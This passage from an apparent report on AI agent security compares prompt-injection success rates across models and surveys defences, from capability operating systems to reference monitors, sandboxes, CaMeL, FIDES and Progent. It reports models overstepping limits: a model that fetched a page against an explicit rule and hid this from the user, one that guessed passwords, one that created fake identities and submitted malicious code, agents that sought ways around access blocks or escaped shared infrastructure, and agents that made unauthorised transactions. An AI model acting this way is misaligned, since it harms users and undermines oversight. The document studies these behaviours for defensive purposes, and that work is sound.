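A simple model with two kinds of scenario fits the figures well. In the model, 37% of scenarios resist every attack in the collection, and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The attacker would then succeed in an average of 4.7% of scenarios after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The 37% and 7.5% come from the measurements at one and a hundred attempts, so only the ten-attempt result tests the model. That result is within half a percentage point of the measured rate. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too.

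An attack that rarely succeeds on the first attempt can thus succeed often when repeated, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. But persistence has diminishing returns. In a screen-based test of the later Opus 4.6 without safeguards, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30 attempts.

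Failures can be concentrated in a single scenario. In Anthropic's screen-based test of Opus 5, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. A developer who finds such a weak spot can train against it, but an attacker who finds it first can exploit it repeatedly. A new technique may also work in scenarios where earlier attacks had all failed.

### Improvement during 2026

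Gray Swan turned a later round of its competition into a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, set in 28 new scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, and the one for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
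| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

For a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the comparison might favor the other companies' models. It might also favor Anthropic's, because Gray Swan gives participating companies the competition attacks that worked on their own models, and the companies can train on those attacks.

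Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 here, despite its training against GPT-Red, but OpenAI's next model, Astra, did improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with its safeguards switched on, against 27.0% for Sol. These results come from a newer and larger set of 1,810 attacks. Sol did worse on this set than on the old one, so Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra's failure rate fell proportionally much further, from 3.77% to 0.21% of attacks. As with Sol, the gain looks larger when OpenAI supplies the attacker.

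Progress has been uneven across models and tests. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of about 1% against the model in its browser extension with new safeguards. Anthropic later built a harder browser test, in which professionals attacked models in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, which had done so well on the Gray Swan benchmark. Only 0.93% succeeded against the smaller Sonnet 5.

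Without safeguards, Opus 5's rate in this test was 3.70%, and attackers broke it in 11 of the 129 environments. With "auto mode" switched on, no attack succeeded. Auto mode blocks some actions as well as screening content, so this result is not due to hardening alone. The same safeguards reduced the number of broken environments from 71 to none for Mythos 5, and from 81 to one for Opus 4.8. Since models of such different robustness all ended up at or near zero, auto mode was probably the main reason for the low numbers. Anthropic gives no figure for screening alone in this test, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from screening and how much from blocking actions.

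Although no attack succeeded in the 129 environments tested, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar environments, by the usual statistical rule of thumb.

### Failures without an attacker

An agent can resist every injection and still do something its user didn't want. Developers train against this too, and add written rules to the agent's instructions.

OpenAI tested this in simulated workplace software, including email, messaging and sales tools. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases. A confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user, reduced this to 8.0%. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. The policy thus helped Sol much more than Astra, which had already learned most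 of the caution in training. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests designed to reveal them. That would worry a company whose agent pays invoices, although OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose.

OpenAI also tested how agents respond to blocks such as an "access denied" message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the outside controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

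Anthropic found Opus 5 less reckless than its predecessors, but the model ignores explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. Analyses of Opus 5's internal activity also found cases where it took destructive actions.

Anthropic found other cases when monitoring its own staff's use. A nearly finished version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. When its permitted tool could not open a page, it acknowledged the rule in its reasoning, argued that the rule didn't really apply, fetched the page anyway and did not tell the user. An earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service during a test and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

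Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no separate goal. Training that rewards finished tasks may contribute to this persistence, so developers also have to reward stopping.

*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a more serious case, in which the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Mythos 5 was the second most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a good score there does not show that a model will keep within its limits when nobody is attacking it.

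### Will prompt injection ever be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. Seven months later, The Decoder contrasted this statement with Opus 5's result of zero in the browser test.

If "solved" means a guarantee, OpenAI is still right. Nobody has shown that a trained model will resist an attack it has never seen, and classifiers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's browser test, the best result without safeguards still left seven of the 129 environments open to attack. Deployed products have also continued to fail. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of those agents was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The attacks came shortly before the release of Opus 5, so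 they don't contradict the newer model's results, but they show how far products can lag behind the best test scores.

If "solved" means rare enough to accept, whether prompt injection is solved depends on the task. People still use email even though scams have not been solved. A single injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, which is low enough for an assistant that summarises news articles, because a successful injection there would usually do little damage.

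Payments are different, because the forger can send his invoice to many companies at almost no cost. If he sent one attack of the benchmark's strength to each of 10,000 companies with agents like Opus 5, he could expect about 20 to succeed. The number might be lower, because he would know less about his targets than Gray Swan's participants did, or higher, because he could develop attacks specifically for Opus 5. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, conclude that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as more robust models. OpenAI likewise advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require a login.

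## What did capability-based operating systems achieve, and why did most fail to spread?

People were redesigning computing environments to contain untrusted software long before AI agents existed. From the 1960s onwards, universities and a few companies built whole computers and operating systems around capabilities, which are tokens that both name an object and grant rights to it. Hardy proposed capabilities as a cure for the confused deputy because they combine these two functions. Several of these systems did most of what their designers hoped. Yet Neumann and Watson (2010) observed in *Capabilities Revisited* that capabilities had found little use in general-purpose computing. Most computers still decide what a program may do mainly by checking whose account it runs under.

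### How a capability works

Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, traces the term "capability" to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT. In their design, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. A program can use only what is on its list, and it refers to each item by its position there. (CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, uses the same word for labels on data.)

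Consider again the text editor that a user opens to correct a letter, and that could also delete the family photographs because it runs under the user's account. On a capability system, opening and saving the letter could work like this:

1. The editor starts with capabilities for its window and the keyboard, but for no files.
2. The user picks `letter.txt` in a file chooser that belongs to the operating system, not to the editor.
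3. The operating system adds an entry to the editor's list, say entry 3, which grants reading and writing of `letter.txt`.
4. The editor saves the letter by asking to write to entry 3.

A faulty or malicious editor could still ruin the letter, but it could not read or change the photographs, even if it knew their names, because no entry on its list refers to them. The user sees no separate permission prompt, since picking the file also gave the editor permission to use it.

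All of this depends on programs being unable to forge capabilities. An ordinary processor has registers that determine which parts of memory a program can reach, and it lets only the operating system load them. The Cambridge CAP computer let any program load these registers, but only with genuine capabilities. In *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System*, Wilkes and Needham (1979) compare this to preventing the unauthorised firing of a gun by guarding the ammunition instead of restricting who may load it. CAP kept capabilities in separate areas of memory, where ordinary programs could not write data. Other designs mark each capability with a hidden tag that programs cannot set.

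### Capabilities and access lists

Permissions can be written as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each file. An access list is a column of this table, stored with the file, and a capability list is a row, stored with the program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that the two methods differ in practice, although many people had concluded that they were equivalent because both come from the same table.

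A capability system can easily give each running program its own list of permissions. Access lists usually name user accounts, so every program that a user starts gets the same permissions. If access lists named individual running programs, the system would have to update them whenever a program started or stopped.

The other difference is that a capability combines a file's name with the permission to use it. With access lists, the two can come from different people, which is how Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy. With capabilities, Tymshare's customer could not have chosen the billing file for his output without already having permission to write to it.

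Miller and colleagues warn that a program using capabilities can still be fooled if it tries every capability it holds until one works. An AI agent has a similar problem when it holds capabilities for both a mailbox and a bank account. The forged invoice could not give the agent new powers, but it could still persuade the agent to misuse its power to pay. The company would need to give it a narrower capability, such as one that only allows payments to listed suppliers.

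### Hydra and the Cambridge CAP computer

Carnegie Mellon University began work on Hydra, an operating system for a machine made of many minicomputers, in the early 1970s. *HYDRA*, by Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the system treated every resource, physical or virtual, as an object that programs reached through capabilities. Users could define new types of object with their own operations, so file systems did not have to be part of the trusted core, as Cohen and Jefferson explain in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*.

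Hydra enforced its rules in software on conventional processors, which was slow. In an appendix to Wilkes and Needham's book, A. J. Herbert writes that moving from one set of permissions to another in such systems was perhaps 1,000 times slower than a simple procedure call in hardware. This is a serious drawback because least privilege works best when programmers split software into many small parts with different permissions, and they will make fewer parts if every move between them is slow.

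CAP moved the checks into hardware and the microprogram that controlled it. The University of Cambridge began planning it in 1970, and by 1976 people inside and outside the research group were using it. Its operating system had no all-powerful mode. The designers divided it into "protected procedures", each with its own capabilities. A program could call such a procedure without gaining access to the data inside.

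Wilkes and Needham report that this made the system more robust. A faulty program soon attempted something it had no capability for, and the hardware stopped it. If some data became corrupted, the designers had to examine only the procedures with capabilities for that data. Faults elsewhere seldom damaged the filing system, and when an expert had to repair it, the cause was usually a disc malfunction. These are the designers' own observations, and they had no comparable conventional system to measure against.

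Even at Cambridge, though, least privilege was hard to maintain. D. J. Cook audited CAP's permissions in 1978 and found many that programs didn't need. One part of the filing system, SINMAN, had gained features gradually, and nobody had noticed that its permissions were no longer properly separated. By the time the designers understood the problem, all the programs that used SINMAN worked, so there was little incentive to change them. For convenience, CAP also gave every program a standard set of capabilities, and many programs didn't need all of them.

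### Why was Intel's iAPX 432 so slow?

Intel's iAPX 432, released in 1981, was an ambitious attempt to sell capability hardware. The processor checked that every memory reference stayed within an object's bounds and that the program had the right to read or write that object. *Instruction Sets and Beyond* (Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues, 1985) reports that the 432 took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, on small benchmarks.

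Colwell and colleagues tested whether the protection checks were to blame for the slow performance by running the benchmarks on Intel's simulator, which recorded what the processor did in every cycle. Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarises a later paper by Colwell's group with further estimates. The table combines the simulator results with those estimates.

| Cause | Effect on the benchmarks | Source |
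|---|---|---|
| Waiting for memory | 25 to 40% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |
| Weak compiler | 25 to 35% loss of throughput | Smotherman |
| New protected context for every procedure call | One benchmark, Dhrystone, would run 20% faster with unprotected calls where appropriate | Colwell and colleagues |
| Design of the instruction set | 5 to 10% loss of throughput | Smotherman |
| Waiting for the instruction decoder | 3% of processor time | Colwell and colleagues |

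The causes overlap, so the percentages can't be added. For example, the compiler increased the overhead of protection by placing every function in its own protected environment, so even trivial calls required a change of environment. Waits for memory were long partly because the chip had no data cache or data registers, which most processors use to avoid fetching the same value repeatedly.

Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because Intel "got some basic things wrong", not because of its object-based design. But his group estimated that the design would still make the processor two to three times slower after those mistakes were fixed. That slowdown is much smaller than the measured gap with the VAX, but still a big handicap for a commercial product.

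The design itself may also have caused some of the faults. *Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008) argues that the object hardware took up so much of the chip that Intel left out caches and registers. Colwell says he found no evidence that a lack of space had forced Intel to shrink the chip's small address cache, but that doesn't explain why the other parts were missing. The processor's reputation may also be somewhat too harsh, judging by a new benchmark from a hobbyist who built a computer around the original chips, reported in Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026). By Colwell's account, the project cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars.

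### KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

Later designers put less into the hardware and kept the trusted software small. KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to create, ran on IBM mainframes. Miller and colleagues cite it as proof that a capability system can confine a program. Its components called factories created new instances of programs. A customer could run another company's program on private data after checking that the new instance had no unauthorised way to send the data out.

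EROS brought similar ideas to ordinary PC processors. Its designers presented it in 1999 as "a fast capability system", and Shapiro and Weber later proved mathematically that its confinement mechanism worked in a model of the system. They did not prove that the program code matched the model.

seL4 is a capability-based kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. It contains about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a computer-checked proof that this code does what its specification requires. The proof rules out classes of error such as crashes and writes past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled code on some processors. They also showed that, in a correctly configured system, the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data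 without the necessary capabilities.

If an editing program on seL4 has no capability for a user's photographs, the kernel will not let it change them. The proof that the kernel enforces this assumes that the hardware works correctly. It doesn't cover the editing program itself, or mistakes in deciding which capabilities to give it. It also doesn't cover timing leaks, in which one program learns something by measuring how long operations take.

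seL4 is also fast, with performance close to that of the best comparable kernels without a proof. In a US military research programme, engineers used it in an unmanned helicopter to separate the flight controls from less trusted software. Professional attackers who started with control of the less trusted part could not break out of it. Engineers could keep existing Linux software by running it inside a compartment on top of seL4, without rewriting it.

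### Can anyone take back a capability or stop it from spreading?

Critics long held that capabilities had two incurable faults: their owners could not revoke them, and programs could pass them on freely.

CAP had no way to revoke capabilities. A user who received a capability for a file could store it permanently. The file's original owner could not cancel that capability, or delete the file while anyone still had a capability for it. Wilkes and Needham thought that a central record of every capability would add too much overhead. They suggested capabilities that expired at the end of a user's session.

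Miller and colleagues describe another way to withdraw access, which David Redell published in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file. She creates a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder only. She keeps a separate capability that can switch the forwarder off. Once she uses it, Bob's capability no longer gives access to the file, and neither do any copies he has given to others. The forwarder adds a step to each request, but KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by caching where the requests led. Alice has to use a forwarder from the start, because she can't withdraw direct access she has already given.

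The objection that capabilities can spread goes back to a 1984 argument by W. E. Boebert. For example, Bob may read secret and public files but write only to secret ones, so that he can't leak secrets. Alice, who may write to a public file, stores her capability for writing to that file inside it. Bob reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if programs can store capabilities anywhere they can store data. Most capability systems prevent it by treating access to data and access to capabilities as separate rights, so Bob could read text from the public file but not take a capability from it. In these systems, Alice also cannot send Bob a capability unless she already has one that lets her communicate with him. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke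 access or confine programs rest on an analysis of how permissions were arranged, which ignored what programs such as forwarders can do with them.

These replies did not persuade everyone. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. In an exchange that Frantz (2015) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Programmers do have to add forwarders, but working systems have used them. Cohen and Jefferson also list revocation and confinement among the problems Hydra had mechanisms to solve.

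Boebert's attack still applies to capabilities that are just strings of characters, since anyone who can copy the string can use it. Many access tokens on the web work this way, including the Railway token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

Capabilities also make some audits harder. An access list shows who can read the payroll file, but on most capability systems an administrator would have to search every program's list of capabilities to find out. Partly for this reason, Levy (1984), in *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, treats whether capabilities could support a secure system as an open question.

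### Why did most capability systems stay marginal?

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, so any explanation depends on the judgement of people who built or studied these systems.

Compatibility was an obstacle. Programs written for ordinary systems can try to open any file by name, which a pure capability system doesn't allow, so somebody has to rewrite them or imitate the old system. *Reflections on an Operating System Design* reports that the designers of CAL-TSS, an early capability system at Berkeley, wanted to simulate the manufacturer's operating system completely so that existing programs could run unchanged. Colwell and colleagues note the commercial value of compatibility for the MicroVAX, a small version of the VAX. Compatible compilers and operating systems were already plentiful when it arrived, an advantage the 432 didn't have.

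Poor performance damaged the reputation of capability systems. Hydra and the 432 were slow for different reasons, but buyers had little reason to care why. Levy's closing chapter, *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, attributes many of the early problems to peculiarities of individual designs and unsuitable hardware. It finds "probably no inherent reason" why a capability system should be slower than a conventional one. seL4's performance supports this view, at least for a small kernel. By the time seL4 appeared, however, decades of software had been written for conventional systems.

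The designs were also complicated. For instance, a system has to find and delete objects that no program can reach anymore, or they will eventually fill the disc. Levy describes this work as complex and resource-intensive.

The benefits were also hard to see. CAP's designers noticed that faults did less damage and were easier to find, but an ordinary user would mostly have noticed that familiar programs were missing or that the machine was slow. Preventing accidents is a difficult benefit to sell, although this is an inference from the systems' history that no one tested on buyers.

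Finally, somebody had to decide which program got which capability. The CAP audit shows that even experts gave out too many. Users could decide instead, but Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro warn that systems which add permissions one at a time can overwhelm people with security dialogs. They recommend granting authority as part of the user's ordinary actions, much as the file chooser does for the text editor.

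### What survived in ordinary systems

Capabilities have spread further as additions to existing systems than as replacements for them.

Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google introduced in 2010, adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. It builds on file descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs already use to refer to open files. Miller and colleagues had called these nearly equivalent to capabilities. A program first opens the files and connections it needs and then enters "capability mode", which it can't leave. There, it can't open anything by its global name and has to work with what it already holds or receives from another program. Old programs still run as before, so developers can convert one program at a time, but a program gets no protection until somebody converts it.

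Phones brought a looser version of the idea to billions of people. Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and require permission to use resources such as the camera, contacts and location. These permissions are mostly broader than true capabilities. An app with full access to the contacts can read every entry for any purpose, so it still has ambient authority over the contacts. The photo picker is closer to a capability system because it gives the app only the pictures the user selects. Phone makers could impose these rules because they controlled the operating system and the main app store, and smartphone apps were largely new.

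WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a browser or other host software. A WebAssembly program can reach the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. WASI, a set of standard interfaces for such programs, lets the host give a program access to a single directory instead of the whole disk. This resembles giving the text editor access to only one file, although the host can also grant far more access than the program needs.

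CHERI revives hardware capabilities. It grew out of the project that Neumann and Watson announced in 2010, a collaboration between the research institute SRI International and Cambridge. Ordinary programs find data in memory with pointers, which are plain numbers. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability that also records where the block of memory begins and ends and what the program may do with it. If a program tries to read past the end of the block, the processor stops it. A hidden tag bit shows whether the capability is genuine, and the processor clears this bit if the program overwrites the capability with ordinary data.

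Wilkes and Needham rejected tags for CAP, partly because of the cost of extra memory. That objection is weaker now. CHERI typically needs one tag bit for every 128 bits of memory, or less than 1% extra. The capabilities themselves use more extra memory than the tags, since they are usually twice the size of the pointers they replace.

Porting software to CHERI can take fairly little work. In 2021, Robert Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of C and C++ code for a desktop system and had to change only about 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. The changes made the programs' use of memory safer but did not divide the programs into compartments with separate permissions, which takes further design work.

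CHERI's commercial use is still at an early stage. Arm began sending a prototype CHERI processor called Morello to researchers and companies in 2022, but did not sell it as a regular product. In 2023, Codasip announced a CHERI processor design that chip makers could license, and SCI Semiconductor has been developing small CHERI chips for embedded devices. As of the end of 2025, the main processors for phones, PCs and servers did not include CHERI.

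### Would the same causes hold back capabilities for AI agents?

Foundation's *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026) argues that agents give people a new reason to care about explicit permissions, because an injected instruction can inherit the user's authority. If Foundation is right, the benefits of capabilities should be easier to see than they were in the 1980s. Foundation has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells Passport, a separate device on which users approve important actions.

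Foundation doesn't expect people to replace Windows or Linux. Passport has its own screen and keys and is separate from the agent's computer, so old applications can still run. This avoids part of the compatibility problem, but the device can protect only actions that require its approval. If the invoice agent can also pay through an ordinary bank login, an attacker can bypass the device.

Granting permissions would still be a burden. Foundation predicts that a system would fail if it made users approve every action. It proposes rules, which somebody would have to write, that allow small requests automatically and refer important ones, such as moving money, to the user.

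In *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy propose giving part of this work to other AI systems. In their planned system, Bastion, an organisation sets the most that an agent may ever access. For each task, a second AI reads the description and lists what the agent doesn't need. The agent then gets everything the organisation allows except what is on that list.

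Suppose *B* contains the folders for invoices, suppliers and contracts. For the task "pay this week's invoices", the second AI might remove the contracts folder. It can never give the agent the payroll folder, because that folder isn't in *B*. But it could leave the contracts folder in by mistake, or remove the suppliers folder and make the task impossible. Omar and colleagues describe a research plan and have not yet reported how often an AI would make such mistakes.

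## What can software around an unchanged agent guarantee?

Without replacing the operating system, a company can restrict its agent by putting a wrapper between the agent and its tools to block certain requests. Training makes harmful requests less likely, but a wrapper can rule out a particular kind of harm whatever the model produces, as long as somebody can express that harm as a rule. The rule may also block legitimate work, so a fair test has to measure both the harm prevented and the legitimate work blocked.

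### Reference monitors and sandboxes

The strictest wrappers contain a reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy. J. P. Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists his three requirements: the monitor must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify.

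For the invoice agent, the monitor could be a short program that compares the account number in each `pay_invoice` request with the supplier list. If the agent could also reach the bank's website through a browser, some payments would bypass the check. If it could add accounts to the supplier list, it could change the policy. If a language model did the checking, nobody could verify its response to every possible request.

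A monitor that meets the requirements lets a company work out its worst case. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker gives the example of an agent that may refund each order only once, and never for more than the purchase price. The company can calculate the most it could lose to refunds, even if it can't predict which injections attackers will invent. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, and his post promotes one of the company's products for enforcing such rules.

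The sample policy in the post is weaker than his example, though. It checks who is asking and whether the amount is below 500, so it would allow ten refunds of 499 for the same order. To enforce one refund per order, the monitor or the refund service would have to record earlier refunds.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. It can stop the agent from bypassing the monitor. In Brooker's design, network controls block all the agent's traffic except to a gateway, where the monitor checks each tool call. A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent by limiting its files. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the access token in a file unrelated to its task, and a sandbox containing only the files for the task would have kept the token out of reach.

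Sandboxes are too coarse to make an agent safe on their own. A sandbox can allow or block contact with a bank, but it can't distinguish a payment to a supplier from a payment to a forger. Isolation can also fail, as it did when agents in OpenAI's evaluations escaped through shared infrastructure.

### How CaMeL would pay the invoices

The supplier list works because the company knows in advance whom it should pay. An email assistant has no such list, since its user may want to write to anyone. It matters more whether an address came from the user's request or from a stranger's message. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks where the address came from.

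CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A planning model decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes, the planning model writes its plan as a Python program. For "pay this week's invoices", a simplified version might look like this:

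```
files = find_attachments(received="this week")
for file in files:
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the supplier's name and the amount due", file)
    supplier = look_up_supplier(bill.name)
    pay_invoice(supplier.name, supplier.account, bill.amount)
```

The payment run would then go as follows:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. It writes the program before any model has read an invoice, so the forger's hidden note can't influence the plan.
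2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, starts to run the program. It finds the ten attachments.
3. The quarantined model reads each attachment and returns a name and an amount. The hidden note may fool it into returning a wrong name or amount, but it can't call a tool or add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The amount came from an outsider's attachment. The account number came from the accounting software, although a name in the attachment determined which supplier's record the software returned.
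5. Before each payment, the interpreter checks the tool, its arguments and their origins against a policy. For example, the policy could require every account number to come from the accounting software.
6. If the payment meets the policy, the interpreter makes it. If not, the interpreter refuses it or asks the employee.

The forger gets nothing, because the program never uses the account number on his invoice. The company can still lose money, at least temporarily, because it pays the real supplier for a bill the supplier never sent. CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the origin of the account number, but the amount has to come from the invoice.

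The policy also helps if the planning model writes a bad program. If the program copied account numbers straight from the invoices, for example, the interpreter would stop the payment to the forger, but also the nine genuine payments.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies check actions one at a time. They have no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as "report every unpaid invoice before finishing".

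### FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's planning model has to commit to a program at the start, whereas FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how FIDES does this safely by attaching labels to data.

An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

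FIDES can then enforce two rules. The agent may take an important action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to that action. The agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under the integrity rule, an ordinary agent could no longer make payments once it had read an outside email. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also limit the answer to yes or no, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain an injected instruction, so a policy can allow the agent to act on it.

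*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley and other universities, describes a system that checks tool calls against a list of rules and doesn't track where data came from. The rules can restrict both the tool and its arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can continue with the user's task. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

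Those changes are an obvious target for an attacker. In the invoice example, the first rules might allow the agent to read attachments and pay accounts on the supplier list. The forger's note might then cause the rule-writing model to add his account. To guard against this, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether a new policy allows any tool call that the current one forbids. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Adding the forger's account would allow a new payment, so Progent would require approval first.

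The deployer can set Progent to refuse every such expansion, accept every one or ask a person. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

Progent is also the easiest of the three systems to add to an existing agent. It can run as a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and its tools, without any change to the agent. But the proxy can't check calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls don't pass through it. CaMeL and FIDES leave the language model unchanged but replace the software that runs it.

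### Protection and cost on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It contains 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 629 security cases that combine these tasks with attackers' goals. In the attack success rates below, the attacker gets one attempt per case.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its intended scope succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

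Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring listed three successes against FIDES, but the researchers checked them and judged them harmless or wrongly scored. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding untrusted text in variables was not enough by itself.

This protection reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments when nobody attacked it, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent under similar policies, without FIDES's variables, completed 42%. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points, partly because o1 was better at using the variables. Some tasks failed because the policies worked as intended. For example,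 many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but FIDES doesn't let an untrusted file trigger a payment.

In its developers' tests, Progent let a few attacks through but reduced utility much less. With GPT-4o, it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the share of completed tasks about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The first set of rules alone cut attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

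A small replication by Narisetty and colleagues found much larger drawbacks. They work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents on the same principle. They tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, and repeated the study three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

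Progent did not always improve security in the same environments where it reduced task completion. In banking, it reduced attack success from 19.0% to 1.9% and left the share of completed tasks unchanged at 31.9%. In the office environment, no attack succeeded even without Progent, but adding it reduced the share of completed tasks from 56.3% to 28.5%.

The weak model may explain many of the lost tasks. In the replication, that model also wrote Progent's rules, which GPT-4o wrote in the original tests. A model that writes rules poorly will probably forbid tools that the agent needs. A company with a stronger model could expect to lose fewer tasks, at least on work as simple as AgentDojo's.

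In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences of several kinds and found that none combined reliable protection, high utility and speed. The defences that limited an agent's actions often cost up to three times as much as running the agent alone, or refused complex tasks early.

### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo suits defences that plan ahead. An agent told to pay a bill, for example, can foresee that it will read the bill and then send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A real task can force such a change, for example when a bank responds to a large payment by emailing a one-time password and the agent has to open a mailbox that the user never mentioned.

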